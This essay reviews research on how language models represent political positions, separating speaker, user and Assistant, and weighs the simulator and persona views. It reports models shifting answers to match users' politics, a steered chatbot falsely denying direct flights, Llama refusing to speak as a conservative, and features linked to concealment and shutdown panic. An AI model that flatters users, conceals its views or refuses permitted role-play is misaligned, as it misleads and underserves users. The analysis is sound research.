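Suppose a user mentions that he volunteers for the Republican Party, pastes in a speech by a socialist and asks the Assistant to summarise it. The conversation then involves the speaker's position, the user's position and whatever stance the Assistant's summary expresses. To summarise the speech well, the model has to keep track of which position belongs to whom. If a probe returns a single left-right score of -0.3, that score could weakly reflect the speech, combine the speech's politics with the user's, or reflect the Assistant's own slant.

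The labels used to study ideology in activations often can't show whether the ideology belongs to the speaker, the user or the model. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave three chat models sentences such as "I support marriage equality and LGBTQ rights" and compared the activations for different outlooks. The activations differed most in the final third of the layers, and those for liberal and conservative sentences were more distinct than those for sentences from rival ethical theories. But each label is attached to a sentence, and the experiment does not vary whether that sentence is a user's remark, a quotation from a senator or a persona's reply.

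### What a barista believes about the milk

Research on false beliefs deals with this problem more carefully. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories with two versions. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the first version and misses it in the second. Each version comes with a statement about the milk, which can be true or false for Noor and true or false in the story:

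| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True for Noor, true in the story | False for Noor, false in the story |
| Noor misses the swap | False for Noor, true in the story | True for Noor, false in the story |

All four combinations occur equally often, so knowing what is true in the story doesn't help predict what Noor believes. A probe that predicts her belief well must use something other than the facts of the story.

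The researchers trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The best probe for the facts of the story averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. The best probe for the main character's belief reached 78.3%, and most belief probes did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. A probe that predicted both labels together got both right 79.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

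They then steered the heads that predicted best. Without steering, Mistral correctly answered questions about the character's belief in 95% of the stories where the character had seen the change. It did so in only 33% of those where the character had missed it, usually reporting the facts instead. Steering along the direction for "true for the character, false in the story" worked best. It raised accuracy to 66% when the character had missed the change, but lowered it to 85% when the character had seen it. The share of stories in which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, compared with 32% when steering along a random direction.

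The same method helped DeepSeek-7B much less. Accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character had missed the change, but fell from 73% to 63% when the character had seen it. The model got both versions right 38% of the time, up from 37%. A model that became more inclined to say "she still thinks it's oat milk", whatever the character had seen, would produce much the same pattern.

The "self" in the paper's title is the all-knowing reader of the story, whom Zhu and colleagues also call the oracle. They take the oracle probes to reflect the model's own belief, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets them similarly. This is a thin sense of self, because the story settles what is in the pitcher and any competent reader will agree about it. A model could keep perfect track of the milk and have no political stance, since no speech settles a question like whether the state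 should own the power companies.

Later results make the thin reading more plausible. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models. Probes reached 95% accuracy on the facts of the story even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and it would be odd to credit so small a model with a point of view on that basis. Probes were less accurate on the character's belief, reaching about 80% in Llama-2 13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is similar in size but was trained on far less text. Post-training raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2 7B.

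The probes for the character's belief also lost accuracy when ten random tokens preceded the statement, whereas the probes for the facts stayed at around 95% or higher. If political representations behave similarly, a probe for someone else's views may need retesting whenever the prompt changes.

### Storing a belief and selecting whose it is

Probes show that a model's activations contain information about a character's belief, but not how the model retrieves that information when asked about it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this retrieval in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories where two characters each fill a container with a different drink. They found that the model tags each drink with the position of its character and container in the story (first or second), and that when asked about a character, it uses the matching tags to retrieve the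 drink.

Their neatest test patches activations from a second story into the original. The correct answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the second. At certain layers, the patch made Llama-3-70B answer "beer", the other drink in the original story. The patch had therefore carried over an instruction about where to look rather than the drink itself.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, separate the content of a belief from its owner even more directly. Their models read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's real colour. One small part of the activations holds the colour. Changing it alters the answer about reality nearly as much as the answer about Anna's belief (87% to 95% of the full effect), so this part does not determine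 whether the colour is the one Anna believes or the real one.

That happens at the end of the question, where a different part of the activations selects between Anna's belief and reality. When the researchers transplanted this part from another example, the model always switched to the other colour in its own text, never to the colour in the example. Removing the part from OLMo-2 7B during ordinary use cut its accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the matching part for reality cut its accuracy about the facts from 100% to 2%.

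As with the later heads in Llama-2, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to what information the model used. In one of the models, a linear probe using only the colour word could identify without error whether the word came from the clause about Anna or the clause about reality, but the part that controlled the colour did not depend on this information.

If a model represents politics the way it represents the colour of the cup, the socialist's call for public ownership could have the same representation whether the speaker, the user or the Assistant endorses it. A probe applied to those words would then detect the position but not who holds it. This would fit Kim and colleagues' immigration essay, in which the reading followed whichever side Mistral was presenting. It is still a guess, because the colours are arbitrary and stated in the text, while a model can infer a senator's politics from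 a name.

Other evidence suggests that models use separate components for what someone believes and for what is true. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that studied questions such as where the 2026 World Cup final takes place when James wrongly believes it is in Los Angeles. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head cut accuracy about what James believes from 86% to 34%. Switching off three others cut accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about James's belief to 100%. Perhaps the model repeats whatever the text mentions when those three heads are off, which would explain both changes. Pythia-1B is a very small model, and this evidence is again about facts, not opinions.

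### The model's picture of its user

Models also represent their users, who, unlike Noor and James, are outside the text being discussed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such representations in Llama-2-13B-chat. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a chosen trait, such as being a teenager or having a university degree. They ended each conversation with "I think the age of this user is", or the same for gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes on the activations at that point. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

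A second set of probes read the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. They were slightly less accurate but worked better for steering. Changing the model's representation of the user changed its advice. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

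The team also built a dashboard that showed the readings during a chat and tried it with 19 people. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. One man noticed that the dashboard identified him as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Although the reading was wrong about his gender, it matched how the model was treating him.

Chen and colleagues did not probe for the user's politics, which would be harder to label separately from the politics of the text. A model asked to write a conversation with a Republican user will probably fill it with Republican opinions. A probe trained on such conversations could learn the politics of the text but appear to have found the user's. To distinguish the two, some of the conversations would need to be about recipes or a socialist's speech.

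Plenty of evidence shows that a user's politics can affect a model's answers, whatever the mechanism. *Framing the Narrative* summarizes earlier work in which larger models and models trained to follow instructions agreed more with users on political questions when told that the user was liberal or conservative. The user doesn't have to ask about politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* entered partisan statements through ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers varied with the politics the statements implied, and the recommendations included going to church.

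The wording of a question can also reveal a user's position, as when someone writes "death tax" for a tax on inheritances. *Framing the Narrative* therefore tests contested terms, political premises and user biographies separately. Someone may use a party's term because it is the only one they have heard, and a model that adopts the term may be responding to the wording without inferring anything about the user.

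### When agreement passes for a default stance

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* also found that ChatGPT's answers with no information about the user were closest to its answers for left-leaning users. This could mean that its default stance is on the left, or it could be the problem that Törnberg and Schimmel raised, with ChatGPT answering to suit a user it assumes is left-leaning. A simple model shows why the two look alike:

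answer = m + k × u

Suppose a model's answer is m + ku, where u is the position it attributes to the user, k is how strongly it shifts towards that position, and m is the answer it would give to a user at 0. Two hypothetical models receive a question that seems to come from a liberal academic with u = -0.5. The first has no lean but adjusts to the user (m = 0, k = 0.6), so it answers at -0.3. The second leans left and does not adjust to the user (m = -0.3, k = 0), so it also answers at -0.3. More questions of the same kind would make the estimate of -0.3 more precise but would not show which model produced it.

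Testing both models with a conservative user (u = +0.5) distinguishes them, because the first now answers at +0.3 and the second still answers at -0.3. By testing a model with users from both sides, a researcher can estimate m from the midpoint of its two answers and k from the gap between them.

The midpoint is reliable only if the model accommodates both sides equally, and Timoneda found that Grok accommodated only conservatives on abortion. For example, if a model's answers score -0.3 with liberals and 0 with conservatives, the midpoint is -0.15, even though its answers to a user in the centre would score -0.3.

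Törnberg and Schimmel measure accommodation by how much closer a model's answers move to those of Democratic survey respondents when the asker claims to be a Democrat, and likewise for Republicans. If models already treat an unidentified asker as a Democrat, the first shift should be small and the second large. But a model that already agrees with Democrats on nearly everything would show the same pattern, because it has little room to agree with them more. Since the shifts alone can't distinguish these explanations, it matters that Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models directly what the asker wanted to hear.

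People seldom announce their party in real conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* has participants compare explanations of ten political topics, written with and without access to their own chat history, and rate how close each is to their views. The ratings capture what matters to a user, but participants might also rate an explanation higher because they like its style.

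### Crossing the speaker, the user and the persona

Noor's stories work because her belief and the facts vary independently. The same approach would work for the Republican volunteer and the socialist's speech, with three things to vary:

- the speaker's side, by replacing the socialist's speech with one by a free-market conservative
- the user's side, by making him a Democratic volunteer
- the persona's side, by telling the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative columnist

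The three labels give eight combinations, and each would need many different speeches. Researchers would take the activations at the same point in every prompt, such as the last token before the reply, and train one probe for each label. They would then test each probe on all three labels, using new speakers and new ways of revealing the user's side, because the user probe might have learned only to detect the word "Republican" in the first line.

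The table gives invented results for two extreme cases. In the first, the model adds the three positions together on one shared direction. In the second, it keeps each position on its own direction.

| Representation | Probe trained on | Accuracy for speaker's side | Accuracy for user's side | Accuracy for persona's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Speaker | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shared | User | 75% | 75% | 75% |
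| Shared | Persona | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Separate | Speaker | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate | User | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Separate | Persona | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A shared direction shows only which side has the majority among the three, and any one of them is on the majority side in six of the eight combinations, or 75%. All three probes would then be the same. A researcher who trained only the user probe might report 75% as modest success in predicting the user's politics, but the other columns would show that it predicts the politics of the speech just as well.

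Real results would probably be messier. A model might use one direction for the speaker and the persona and a separate one for the user, because it has to produce the arguments of the first two. Results may also depend on where researchers take the activations. If Steele and colleagues' findings carry over, probes would transfer well at the words that express a position and poorly at the point where the model selects whose position to give. The persona might not appear on the ideology direction at all. In Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment, assigning a persona changed which side's words the model placed near "good".

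Steering would show whether the model uses the separate directions. Researchers could push the user direction from Republican to Democratic, then ask the model for the speaker's politics, a guess at the user's party, and the summary. If only the guess and the tone of the summary change, the model has a representation of the user that affects its answers, as Tam's claim about mirroring requires. If the model also describes the socialist as more moderate, the steering has changed more than its representation of the user.

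None of the three labels describes the Assistant. To describe it, researchers would need to run the same prompts with no persona assigned and collect ratings of the summaries the Assistant writes. If its summaries of the socialist were warmer than its summaries of the free-marketeer by the same amount for Democratic and Republican volunteers, agreement with the user could not explain the difference. One speech might still be better than the other, which is another reason to use many speeches. The ratings would not show whether the model also marks the Assistant's words as its own.

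## The simulator view and how well models imitate partisans

On the simulator view, everything a language model writes is an imitation of whoever would plausibly have written the text. When it summarizes a socialist's speech, for example, it is imitating a helpful assistant. If that is right, the model has no political slant of its own. The view can also be tested, because a program that only imitated, and did so perfectly, would portray Republicans and Democrats equally convincingly.

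### Authors with beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas starts from the belief-desire-intention model, a standard account of how agents come to act. An author has beliefs (B) about how the world is and desires (D) about how it should be. These lead to an intention (I), such as turning readers against a gun law, and the intention leads to an utterance (U). Each step is a random draw:

(B, D) ~ p(agent)

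I ~ p(intention | B, D)

U ~ p(utterance | I)

The training data contain only the utterances. Unlike a columnist, who has views before she starts writing, a model begins with no commitment to any set of beliefs. Suppose it has written "Background checks are" and draws "useless" as the next word. The text is now much more likely to be a conservative's, so the rest of the paragraph will probably be conservative too.

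Andreas built a computer version of his imaginary encyclopedia to test whether a model can infer what kind of author it is dealing with, and whether that inference affects what it writes. Three kinds of author contributed equally to the encyclopedia's 10,000 articles: those who believe one set of propositions, those who believe another, and those who believe both. He trained a small network on the articles without labeling them by author.

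Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time.

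He says this network, as a whole, is "clearly not" an agent with something to communicate, because its beliefs change from one article to the next. In a footnote he applies the same reasoning to real models. If the people who wrote the training text had incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition. Only the authors it is modelling at the moment have beliefs.

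His real-world example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. The network never saw the star ratings, but a single number in its activations predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that number at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, but this gives no reason to think the network had its own opinion of the products.

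### Thinking of a senator

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply similar reasoning to chatbots. They call the program a simulator and the characters it plays simulacra, and credit these terms to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, whose character takes shape as the scene goes on. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model maintains all of them as possibilities, some more probable than others. The researchers call this a superposition.

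A game of twenty questions illustrates the idea. A user asks a chatbot to think of a US senator and learns from its answers that the senator is a Republican, a man and a southerner. The user then gives up, and the chatbot names a senator who fits. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may well name a different senator who also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

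A political opinion might work the same way. A chatbot that gives a liberal answer when asked what it thinks of gun control might give a conservative one if the user regenerates the response. If so, the liberal answer would not be evidence of a hidden opinion, just as the first name was not evidence that the model had a particular senator in mind.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". They write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". But they say this about base models and set aside the reinforcement learning that commercial chatbots go through.

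### From imitation to having no stance

Applied to politics, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model writes what some author would plausibly have written in the same context.
2. Any political stance in the text belongs to that author.
3. Therefore, the model has no political stance.

The premise about authors is a fair description of a good base model, though Andreas himself points out that training data include text from automated processes and text written with no particular intention to communicate. The premise fits post-trained models less well, because reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses whether or not anyone has ever written like that.

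Post-training also changes how models simulate characters. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between two answers. After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

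A defender could reply that the trained model imitates a new author who writes exactly what the scoring procedure rewards. That would keep the premise true but make it almost empty, because we can imagine an author for any text.

The premise about whose stance the text expresses is an empirical claim about how accurate the imitation is. Suppose a model writes a speech for Rand Paul that is noticeably more moderate than he is. The cause could be an offset that shifts every voice, like the one in the invented Model 4, or ignorance of his views. Either way, the speech doesn't express the position of Paul, the author the prompt asked for.

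Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because a model that always imitates somebody may still imitate some people more often than others.

### A prompt that names no author

"Write a paragraph about background checks for gun buyers" names no author, so the model has to fill the gap. In effect, it gives each possible author a a probability, and the expected position of the paragraph is

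D = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × s(a)

where s(a) is the author's place on a left-right scale. Suppose the plausible authors are 40% liberals at -0.6, 35% centrists at 0 and 25% conservatives at +0.5. Then D is -0.24 + 0.125, or about -0.12. The model leans slightly left even though every paragraph is a faithful imitation of somebody.

Andreas's encyclopedia could easily have produced such a lean. He used equal numbers of each kind of author, and the network produced articles of each kind in nearly equal proportions. If he had used twice as many authors of the first kind as of each other kind, about half of the network's articles would presumably have fitted that kind, and a sample of them would have shown a consistent lean.

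Defenders of the simulator view can answer that a number like -0.12 describes the prompt and the training text rather than the model's own opinion, just as a library with more books by socialists than by conservatives doesn't have an opinion on public ownership. Writing the same request in the style of a hunting forum makes the model more likely to imitate other authors, and training it on a different collection of documents also changes the number.

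The simulator view is a good account of where the lean might come from, but the lean still exists. Unlike a library, where the reader chooses the book, a model given no author's name still has to write something, and its parameters determine how often the answer is liberal. Most people also got their politics partly from what they read and whom they grew up with, and we still call those politics their own. A model's default stance is an average over its answers, so it can have one regardless of what produced them. The simulator view is better understood as denying that this average reflects an underlying standpoint.

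If the lean simply reflects the training text, as the defenders argue, a base model trained on more conservative text should lean further right, by about as much as the mix of authors changed. Researchers could test this prediction by training small models on collections of text whose political make-up they know. A lean that appears only after post-training would need another explanation.

How the program picks its words also affects how firm its stance looks. Suppose 55% of the plausible authors would answer "support" to a question about a gun law and 45% would answer "oppose". If the program draws its answers at random in these proportions, about 55% of them will be "support". If it always picks the most probable answer, all of them will be "support", and a slight majority among the plausible authors will look like a firm conviction.

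Aldahoul and colleagues found that models answer very consistently when a prompt is repeated word for word. This doesn't rule out a superposition. A model that could be any of several people might be expected to vary its answers more, but it would be just as consistent if one kind of author dominated the mix or if its settings favoured the most probable words.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers use persona prompts to try out surveys and replicate experiments, so it matters to them how well models imitate people. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues as an example of this practice, and one by Santurkar and colleagues from the same year as an example of checking models' answers against surveys of real people. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because models have changed a great deal since then.

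A model that changes its answers a lot when given a partisan persona may still imitate partisans poorly. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement, but a model agrees 95% of the time when playing a Republican and 5% of the time when playing a Democrat. The model is right that Republicans agree more often, but it exaggerates the gap from 20 percentage points to 90.

Exaggeration of this kind is fairly easy to correct. The log odds of an answer are

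z = log(p / (1 - p))

which gives 2.94 for 95% and 0.41 for 60%. Dividing the model's log odds by about 7.3 for both personas brings its answers back to 60% and 40%. This is called temperature calibration. It can't help a model that has the groups the wrong way round, since dividing by a positive number never changes the order.

Zhou and colleagues found both problems when they compared models with human surveys. The post-trained version of a model always reacted more strongly to personas, but choosing it could make the match with real people worse. Calibration mostly corrected this, but errors in the order of the groups remained. The study isn't specifically about partisans, and its personas vary in many ways, from health to daily habits, but a researcher simulating Republicans could make the same mistake in choosing a model.

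They also give a reason not to generalise from one model's imitation of Republicans to another's. To predict how post-training changes the effects of personas in one model, they used the pattern measured in another and adjusted only its overall strength. In 40 of 42 transfers, this predicted answers to new questions less accurately than scaling every persona's effect by the same factor. Rewording the prompt made predictions similarly worse in some models.

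### The same label pushing the wrong way

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with political labels. They had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, among them a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. They then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" added to every description, and again with "left-libertarian" added instead. The three runs produced over 260 million answers.

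The table shows the average shift each label caused, on scales from -10 to 10. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or towards authoritarian answers.

| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | -1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.74 | -0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
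| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.83 | -0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | -1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | -1.02 | -1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -0.90 | -1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | -1.77 | -2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both scales. The left-libertarian label did so in the three large models and in Llama 3.1 8B, but it moved the other three small models to the economic right. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right under the left-libertarian label than under the right-authoritarian one. In a brief test, GPT-5.1 behaved broadly like the large models.

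The personas had further to move to reach the right than the left, so their bigger shifts to the right in the table don't establish that models imitate the right better. Without any label, most of their answers were already in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. If the average persona starts at -3 on the economic scale, and the two labels stand for positions at -6 and +6, then a perfect imitation moves 3 points for the left label and 9 points for the right.

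The shifts in the wrong direction are harder to explain away, but they may have more to do with the word "libertarian" than with the left. In American usage, a libertarian usually favours free markets as well as personal freedom. The three models that shifted the wrong way became more libertarian on social questions and more right-wing on economic ones, as an American libertarian would be. Perhaps the second half of the label influenced them more than the first. Replacing the label with "social democrat" or a short list of opinions would test this.

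Bernardelle and colleagues measure how far each label moves a model, but they don't compare the results with the answers of real left-libertarians or right-authoritarians. Their study can therefore show that a model moved in the wrong direction, but not how closely the other models matched these groups. Hardly anyone identifies as a right-authoritarian, so that label tests how a model imitates an extreme rather than an ordinary Republican.

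The unlabelled personas better illustrate what Andreas describes. History-related personas tended to answer to the economic left of the average persona, and business-related ones to the right. Much of the difference came from a few statements, including ones about regulating companies and selling drinking water. The models seem to infer an author's politics from an occupation, although some descriptions stated the politics directly, such as "socialist historian from Oxford".

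The range of views grew with model size. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the personas' positions covered 29% of the left-libertarian quarter of the compass but only 6% of the right-authoritarian quarter. In Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 62% and 50%. A small model's poor coverage of the right-authoritarian quarter might therefore reflect its limited ability. It might also reflect the collection of personas, which doesn't represent any real population and may include more people with typically left-leaning jobs than typically right-leaning ones.

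### Refusing to speak as a conservative

Models sometimes decline to imitate a partisan. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B 126 political questions under nine conditions, which combined three roles (itself, a liberal or a conservative) with liberal arguments, conservative arguments or none. Telling a model to be a conservative had more effect than showing it conservative arguments. Gemma readily answered as either a liberal or a conservative, while Llama often declined to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues.

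Kabir proposes that Llama may refuse because it lacks the internal features it needs to reason as a conservative, rather than because of safety training, which would be the usual explanation. He calls the missing quality ideological depth. A model has more of it if it can follow political instructions in either direction without failing, and if its activations contain a richer set of political features.

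Steering produced a similar contrast. As Kabir pushed the models towards conservative answers, Gemma gave steadily more of them, while Llama mostly gave more refusals. He then counted features with sparse autoencoders, the tool Tam used to split a probe's reading into parts. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama.

That ratio probably overstates the difference in political knowledge. It includes every feature that responds to a political statement, and some of those may reflect grammar or formality. When Kabir counted only features that were more active on one side of his liberal and conservative examples than on the other, Gemma had roughly twice as many as Llama. The two autoencoders also come from different research groups, and Llama's was trained on the base model, not the chat model. Kabir acknowledges that an autoencoder's training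 data could affect the comparison.

His best evidence is an ablation in which he switched off 71 of Gemma's most salient political features. Gemma had hardly ever refused before, but it then began to refuse on most topics. So damage to a model's political features can cause refusals, though this doesn't show that Llama refuses for the same reason. The main text also doesn't report what happens when 71 random features are switched off. That comparison would help, because any sufficiently large disruption might make a model fall back on a stock reply.

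Other results make ignorance an unlikely explanation for Llama. Bernardelle and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B moved further towards right-authoritarian answers than any of the other small models. Kozlowski and colleagues found that a conservative persona reorganised the same model's activations about as strongly as a liberal one. The refusals are also concentrated on abortion, where conservative views are among the best-documented facts in American politics. Gaps in Llama's knowledge of conservatives would be more likely on obscure subjects.

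### Describing a group and speaking as one of its members

When a model answers the questions but plays one side less accurately, there are two main explanations. It may know less about that side, or its default stance may pull every persona part of the way towards itself. The pull could be as simple as

position as the persona = (1 - w) × t + w × D

where t is the position the model attributes to the group, D is its default stance, and w is the strength of the pull. Suppose conservatives are really at +0.5 and liberals at -0.5, the model knows this, its default stance is -0.3, and w is 0.25. Its conservative then speaks at +0.30 and its liberal at -0.45. The conservative is off by 0.20 and the liberal by only 0.05, although the model knows both groups equally well and the pull is equally strong for both.

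In this case, the further a group is from the model's default stance, the worse the model imitates it. An offset applied to every voice would instead move both speakers by the same amount.

A second model might have no pull at all (w = 0) but mistakenly place conservatives at +0.30 and liberals at -0.45. Its speeches would be identical to those of the first model. To distinguish them, a researcher can ask each model to describe the groups as well as to speak for them:

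| | Real position | Pull: described | Pull: spoken | Missing knowledge: described | Missing knowledge: spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Liberals | -0.50 | -0.50 | -0.45 | -0.45 | -0.45 |

The researcher might ask the model what share of Republicans favour a ban on some kind of gun. She would then ask it several hundred times whether it favours the ban, each time telling it to answer as a Republican with randomly chosen characteristics, and compare both results with a recent poll. If the model's estimate matches the poll but the personas' answers are too liberal, the model has more accurate information about Republicans than it uses when answering as one. If both are wrong by the same amount, its information about Republicans is probably wrong.

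A model's picture of partisans may also be out of date. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that names France as the football world champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. A model that imitates Republicans as they were several years ago makes the same kind of error, which should also appear when it describes them.

In none of Kabir's nine conditions does the model describe partisans' views. Adding such a condition would directly test his explanation. If Llama can explain why conservatives oppose abortion, in terms that conservatives themselves find accurate, but refuses to say the same things in the first person, then it doesn't lack the relevant knowledge. Asking for descriptions would also improve the ablation. If the 71 features hold Gemma's political knowledge, then removing them should spoil its descriptions of conservatives as well as its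 speeches. If only the speeches get worse, the features have more to do with taking on a role.

A model that lacks knowledge about conservatives is still a simulator, though an imperfect one, and more or better text about them should improve it. But if the model's default stance influences its personas, then part of the stance in a speech it writes for Rand Paul comes from that default rather than from Paul, and the simulator view's premise that every stance belongs to the imitated author is false.

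The test has weaknesses. A model may have memorised the poll, so polls conducted after its training ended are safer. Quoting a percentage is also easier than making a case, and a model could correctly report that most Republicans oppose a law without being able to argue as they do. Asking for reasons as well as numbers, and having Republicans judge them, would reduce this problem. It is harder to rule out a slant in the description itself, because the Assistant gives it. An Assistant that leans left might describe conservatives as more extreme than they are, and its own lean might then pull its speech back towards the centre when it speaks as one. The two errors would roughly cancel, and a researcher who looked only at the speeches would conclude that the model imitates conservatives well.

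## The persona view and the Assistant as holder of the default stance

If a default stance influences the speeches a language model writes for Rand Paul, something presumably holds that stance. One candidate comes from the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines a character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can imitate. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They are wary of attributing beliefs or values to the language model itself, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with Hamlet.

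### How training could give the Assistant a political side

Marks and colleagues claim that pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. In their account, each example reply in post-training serves as evidence, making the hypotheses that predicted it more probable and the others less so. The result is still a distribution, so context and chance affect which version of the Assistant appears. They also claim that the best way to predict a chatbot's behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

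One of their examples is a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. People who used such names mostly lived in that period, so the training made a 19th-century speaker more probable.

A political slant could arise in the same way, even if no training example is about politics. Suppose the earlier mix of 40% liberals, 35% centrists and 25% conservatives, with its expected position of about -0.12, gives a model's initial probabilities for the Assistant. Post-training then teaches a careful, polite style, and each example has a probability of 0.6 if the Assistant is liberal, 0.5 if centrist and 0.4 if conservative. By Bayes' rule,

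p(type | example) = p(type) × p(example | type) / p(example)

After one example, the probabilities are 47%, 34% and 19%, and the expected position is -0.18. After ten, they are 87%, 12% and 1%, and the expected position is -0.52, so a weak association between style and politics has produced a clear slant.

Marks and colleagues, however, think it is somewhat too strong to treat post-training as only this kind of updating. A model could also learn the style without concluding anything about politics. It is unclear whether the style would push a model left or right. Many people would associate it with liberal academics, but in Tam's study the feature for citations and formal language responded mostly to Republican tweets.

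The persona selection model also suggests a risk in training chatbots to deny having political views. Marks and colleagues discuss the parallel case of emotions. Someone who is warm but denies having any feelings seems to be hiding them, and a model may infer the same about an Assistant that talks this way. Similarly, training an Assistant to say "I have no political opinions" when its answers lean left might produce a character that conceals its opinions. "I'd rather not share an opinion on abortion" would be a safer reply to train, because it needn't be false.

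Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does, that it is the same in every context, or that the model always stays in character and plays the part well. They also accept that post-training can teach new abilities. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the view hard to test on political behaviour. If a chatbot is asked about abortion, the view can explain different answers to liberals and conservatives by the different context they supplied, and identical answers by the Assistant having a firm opinion.

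### Shared features for the Assistant and other characters

Evidence from inside models is more specific. Marks and colleagues collect several features, found with sparse autoencoders, that respond both to the Assistant's own situation and to characters in stories:

| Model | Feature | Active for the Assistant when | Also active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Inner conflict | It faces an ethical dilemma | Stories about characters facing one |
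| Claude Opus 4.5 | Holding back one's true thoughts | It fails to reveal something it knows | Stories about characters who conceal their thoughts or feelings |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Panic | Someone threatens to shut it down | Descriptions of people panicking |

These features can also influence the Assistant's behavior. When researchers added features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm to a model's activations, the Assistant showed the corresponding trait.

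The features of pre-trained and post-trained models do not overlap completely. Marks and colleagues cite work that found some features only in post-trained models, in one case under 1% of the total. These features often relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the overlap look larger than it is. Even a small set of new features could matter a great deal for politics, since some chatbots often refuse to take a side.

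### Whether a senator's direction also holds the Assistant's politics

The political inference from these findings runs as follows:

1. A model represents the politics of the speakers it writes for on an ideology direction.
2. It represents the Assistant's traits with the same features as other characters' traits.
3. Therefore, the Assistant's political position lies on the same direction as a senator's.

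If this is right, a probe trained on senators could measure the Assistant's stance, once researchers knew which reading is neutral. The model would store political knowledge and political stance in the same place, and the two would differ in whom the model assigns a position to. Real models would resemble the invented Model 2, whose Assistant had the same position as a fairly liberal senator.

Marks and colleagues do not make this argument. It extrapolates from traits such as panic and secrecy to politics, and its second premise is only partly established.

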